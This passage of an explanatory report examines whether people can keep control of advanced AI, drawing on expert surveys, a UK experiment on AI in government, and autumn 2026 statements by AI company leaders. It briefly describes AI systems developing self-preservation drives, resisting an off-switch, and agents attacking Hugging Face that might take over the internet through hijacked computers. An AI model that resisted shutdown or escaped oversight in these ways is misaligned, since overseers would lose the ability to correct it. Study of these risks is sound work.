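This criticism is fair against any account that treats the outcome as inevitable, but it is weaker against the mechanism itself. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order for decades. His more recent example is the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who won limits on the use of AI. They had bargaining power because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that power, and they also assume that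 a state with AI policing could hold off a revolt. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist.

Jedlička's point about differences between countries may be more reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global loss of influence, but the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and will probably adopt it at different speeds. Countries that move slowly would keep skills that others had lost, and the others could compare their own results with theirs. A ministry with ten caseworkers left could then borrow some from a neighbour, unless the same pressure to save money had led the neighbour to cut its caseworkers too.

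## What experts and the public believe about keeping control

People's willingness to hand power to machines depends partly on whether they expect to lose control of them. Most AI surveys cover when machines will match people or how likely a catastrophe is. A few cover control itself, and in those, researchers in the same field disagree about whether advanced AI will have aims of its own and whether people could switch it off.

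### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The 111 people who replied (about 10%) rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements relate to control. The last three columns show average ratings.

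| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
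| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The wording affects these results. The first statement is absolute, so someone who thinks an off-switch would nearly always work has to disagree with it. At least 20% of participants must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, but a journalist could use the figure for either one to describe what experts think.

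Participants who expected AI systems to remain tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that people can switch the systems off. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". In the opposing view, AI is an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop drives of its own, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Participants who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average rating of 3.4, while those who never wanted anyone to build it gave 1.8.

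The camps are probably looser than their names suggest. Field identified them from correlations between pairs of answers, some as low as 0.25, which means one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The academics' averages on the first four statements are also close to the middle of the scale, so many academics may belong to neither camp.

The camps also differed in how familiar they were with safety research. Of all participants, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard the name. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

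Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. It is also plausible that people who already worry about losing control are more likely to read about it. Field's experiment gives the first explanation little support. Participants read one of four short passages, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Their views barely changed, whichever passage they had read. However, each passage took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

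The mix of participants also affects the results. Every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, so these figures probably come from seven people, most of whom Field found through a single fellowship in Cambridge. If safety researchers and academics had each made up half the sample, the average for "overstated" would have been 2.42 instead of 3.13, and the survey would have found that experts mostly reject the statement.

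### The odds that researchers give

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants, about 15% of those invited. Some participants estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 10%. Others estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause the same outcome in any way, and their median answer was 5%.

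The two questions differed only slightly in wording, but the median for the narrower event was double the median for the broader one. The broader event includes the narrower one, so it can't be less likely. Different people answered the two versions, so chance may explain part of the difference. Naming a specific cause may also have made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited (10%) replied, and that 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those invited by mistake. The median for the broader question rose from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at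 least 25%.

None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that people will lose control of AI. A respondent could reasonably answer zero while expecting humanity to hand its decisions to AI and live well afterwards, which Davidson thinks is possible. Another could give a high answer to the broader question because they expect people to keep control of AI and use it to destroy each other.

The low response rate adds uncertainty. About 760 people gave a probability of at least 10%, only 4% of those invited, and nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. For the 2023 round, the researchers checked whether some groups were more likely to respond and found that most responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but they could compare only some characteristics, and people with the same job and background can still differ in how much they worry about AI.

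Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts sample, because those companies now publish less at the venues it was drawn from. Their views may differ from those of academics. Field and co-authors interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers might be better informed because they see unreleased systems that academics don't, but they have also chosen to work at companies that expect rapid progress.

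In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. Most saw the main dangers in how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

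Experts might be right about control even if surveys measure their views imperfectly. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that they have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. Answers to the latest AI Impacts survey are another reason for doubt. Participants put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but those asked when machines could take over every occupation gave 2098. Such surveys are more useful for finding the assumptions on which researchers disagree, such as whether advanced systems will develop drives of their own. Experiments are needed to find out whether an off-switch works on a system that resists.

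Foreign policy experts worry about a different kind of control, that of governments over AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, published in July 2026, found almost universal agreement that governments are failing to keep pace with AI, and that AI companies are already gaining power relative to the public sector. A government could lose control of these companies even if they had perfect control of their systems.

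### Why people feel they lose control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how handing some government decisions to AI affects people's sense of control. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online panel that pays participants, and analysed the answers of 1,198. The sample matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation, but it left out people who don't join online panels, who may feel differently about AI.

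Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare and bail. For each topic, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions. One described human officials doing the work, one described AI doing it with clear benefits, and three described AI with those benefits and a risk. After each description, participants rated two statements from 1 to 7: "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". A higher average means people felt less in control.

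| What participants read | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| Benefits, but people can't fully challenge its decisions | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but nobody can easily see how it decides | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but the state loses its own staff and skills and comes to depend on AI | 5.43 |

The second version raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but also made people feel less in control. When the researchers added any of the three risks, trust fell below its level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the state to use less AI. The share who felt a loss of control (an average score above the scale's midpoint) rose from 45% with human officials to 82% with the warning about dependence.

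Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government introduces AI, people like the faster service, and the government uses more of it. Citizens notice only later that they can't challenge the AI's decisions and that the government can't manage without it. The ministry that replaced its caseworkers followed the same path. The experiment supports one part of this account, that people object once they're told about the risks. It can't show that they would discover those risks in time on their own.

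The 45% baseline means that nearly half of these participants felt a loss of control before AI was involved. It is also unclear how much of the remaining effect is specific to AI, because no version warned that human officials were unaccountable or hard to understand, and such a warning might also have lowered people's sense of control. Every use of AI in the study lowered that sense, and nothing raised it. But no version described a safeguard, such as a guaranteed appeal to a person, which is the kind of measure most likely to raise it.

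People can also feel more or less in control than they are. A claimant may feel powerless even though a human appeal officer would readily correct a mistake in her case. Another may feel secure because her payments arrive on time, even as the ministry loses its last experienced caseworkers.

### What the heads of AI companies said in autumn 2026

The leaders of the two leading AI companies also expressed doubts about control that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The second was the attack on Hugging Face, because a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire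 internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

Amodei wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then global coordination. Anthropic committed itself to the first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he wrote that whether people lose control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

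Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed pacing in September and told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. In early November he wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also rejected a gradual handover to AI. In an interview covered by Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman said that preventing such a handover would require companies to consider competitive pressure and both accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

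On 30 November, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. This differs from Amodei's view that careful construction can make the risks very small, and is closer to Rost's view that government depends on comparable minds. Their proposal also conflicts with Luuk's advice to restrict what a system can reach instead of how intelligent it is.

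Limiting a model's intelligence requires a way to measure it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base its thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it measures only part of the capability gap. Two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in strategic skill after further training, and in power if somebody gives only one of them tools and passwords.

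Both men have commercial reasons for what they write. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible stock market listing. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful may attract investors, and rules that a large company can afford may keep out smaller rivals. But slower progress also costs these companies money, which gives them a reason not to call for it. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

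Amodei's belief that developers can make the risks very small is also convenient for Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the most advanced AI to raise standards across the industry. That motive doesn't make the belief false, but it is a reason to judge the belief by his evidence rather than his position.

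In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, O'Shei (2026) criticises Altman for warning about a future that has already begun. He writes that software developers who refuse AI tools, though free to do so, will lose their jobs to colleagues who use them. He offers no figures, and losing a choice at work is very different from losing control of civilisation. But the same competitive pressure leads the insurer to drop its human checks, and a company that sells AI tools profits from that pressure.

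The leaders' statements are better evidence of what their companies might support than of whether control will last. Neither man is in Field's "controllable tool" camp, unlike LeCun, who expects people to stay in charge of smarter machines. Even sincere confidence from any of them would prove little, as the failure of OpenAI's sandbox in July showed.
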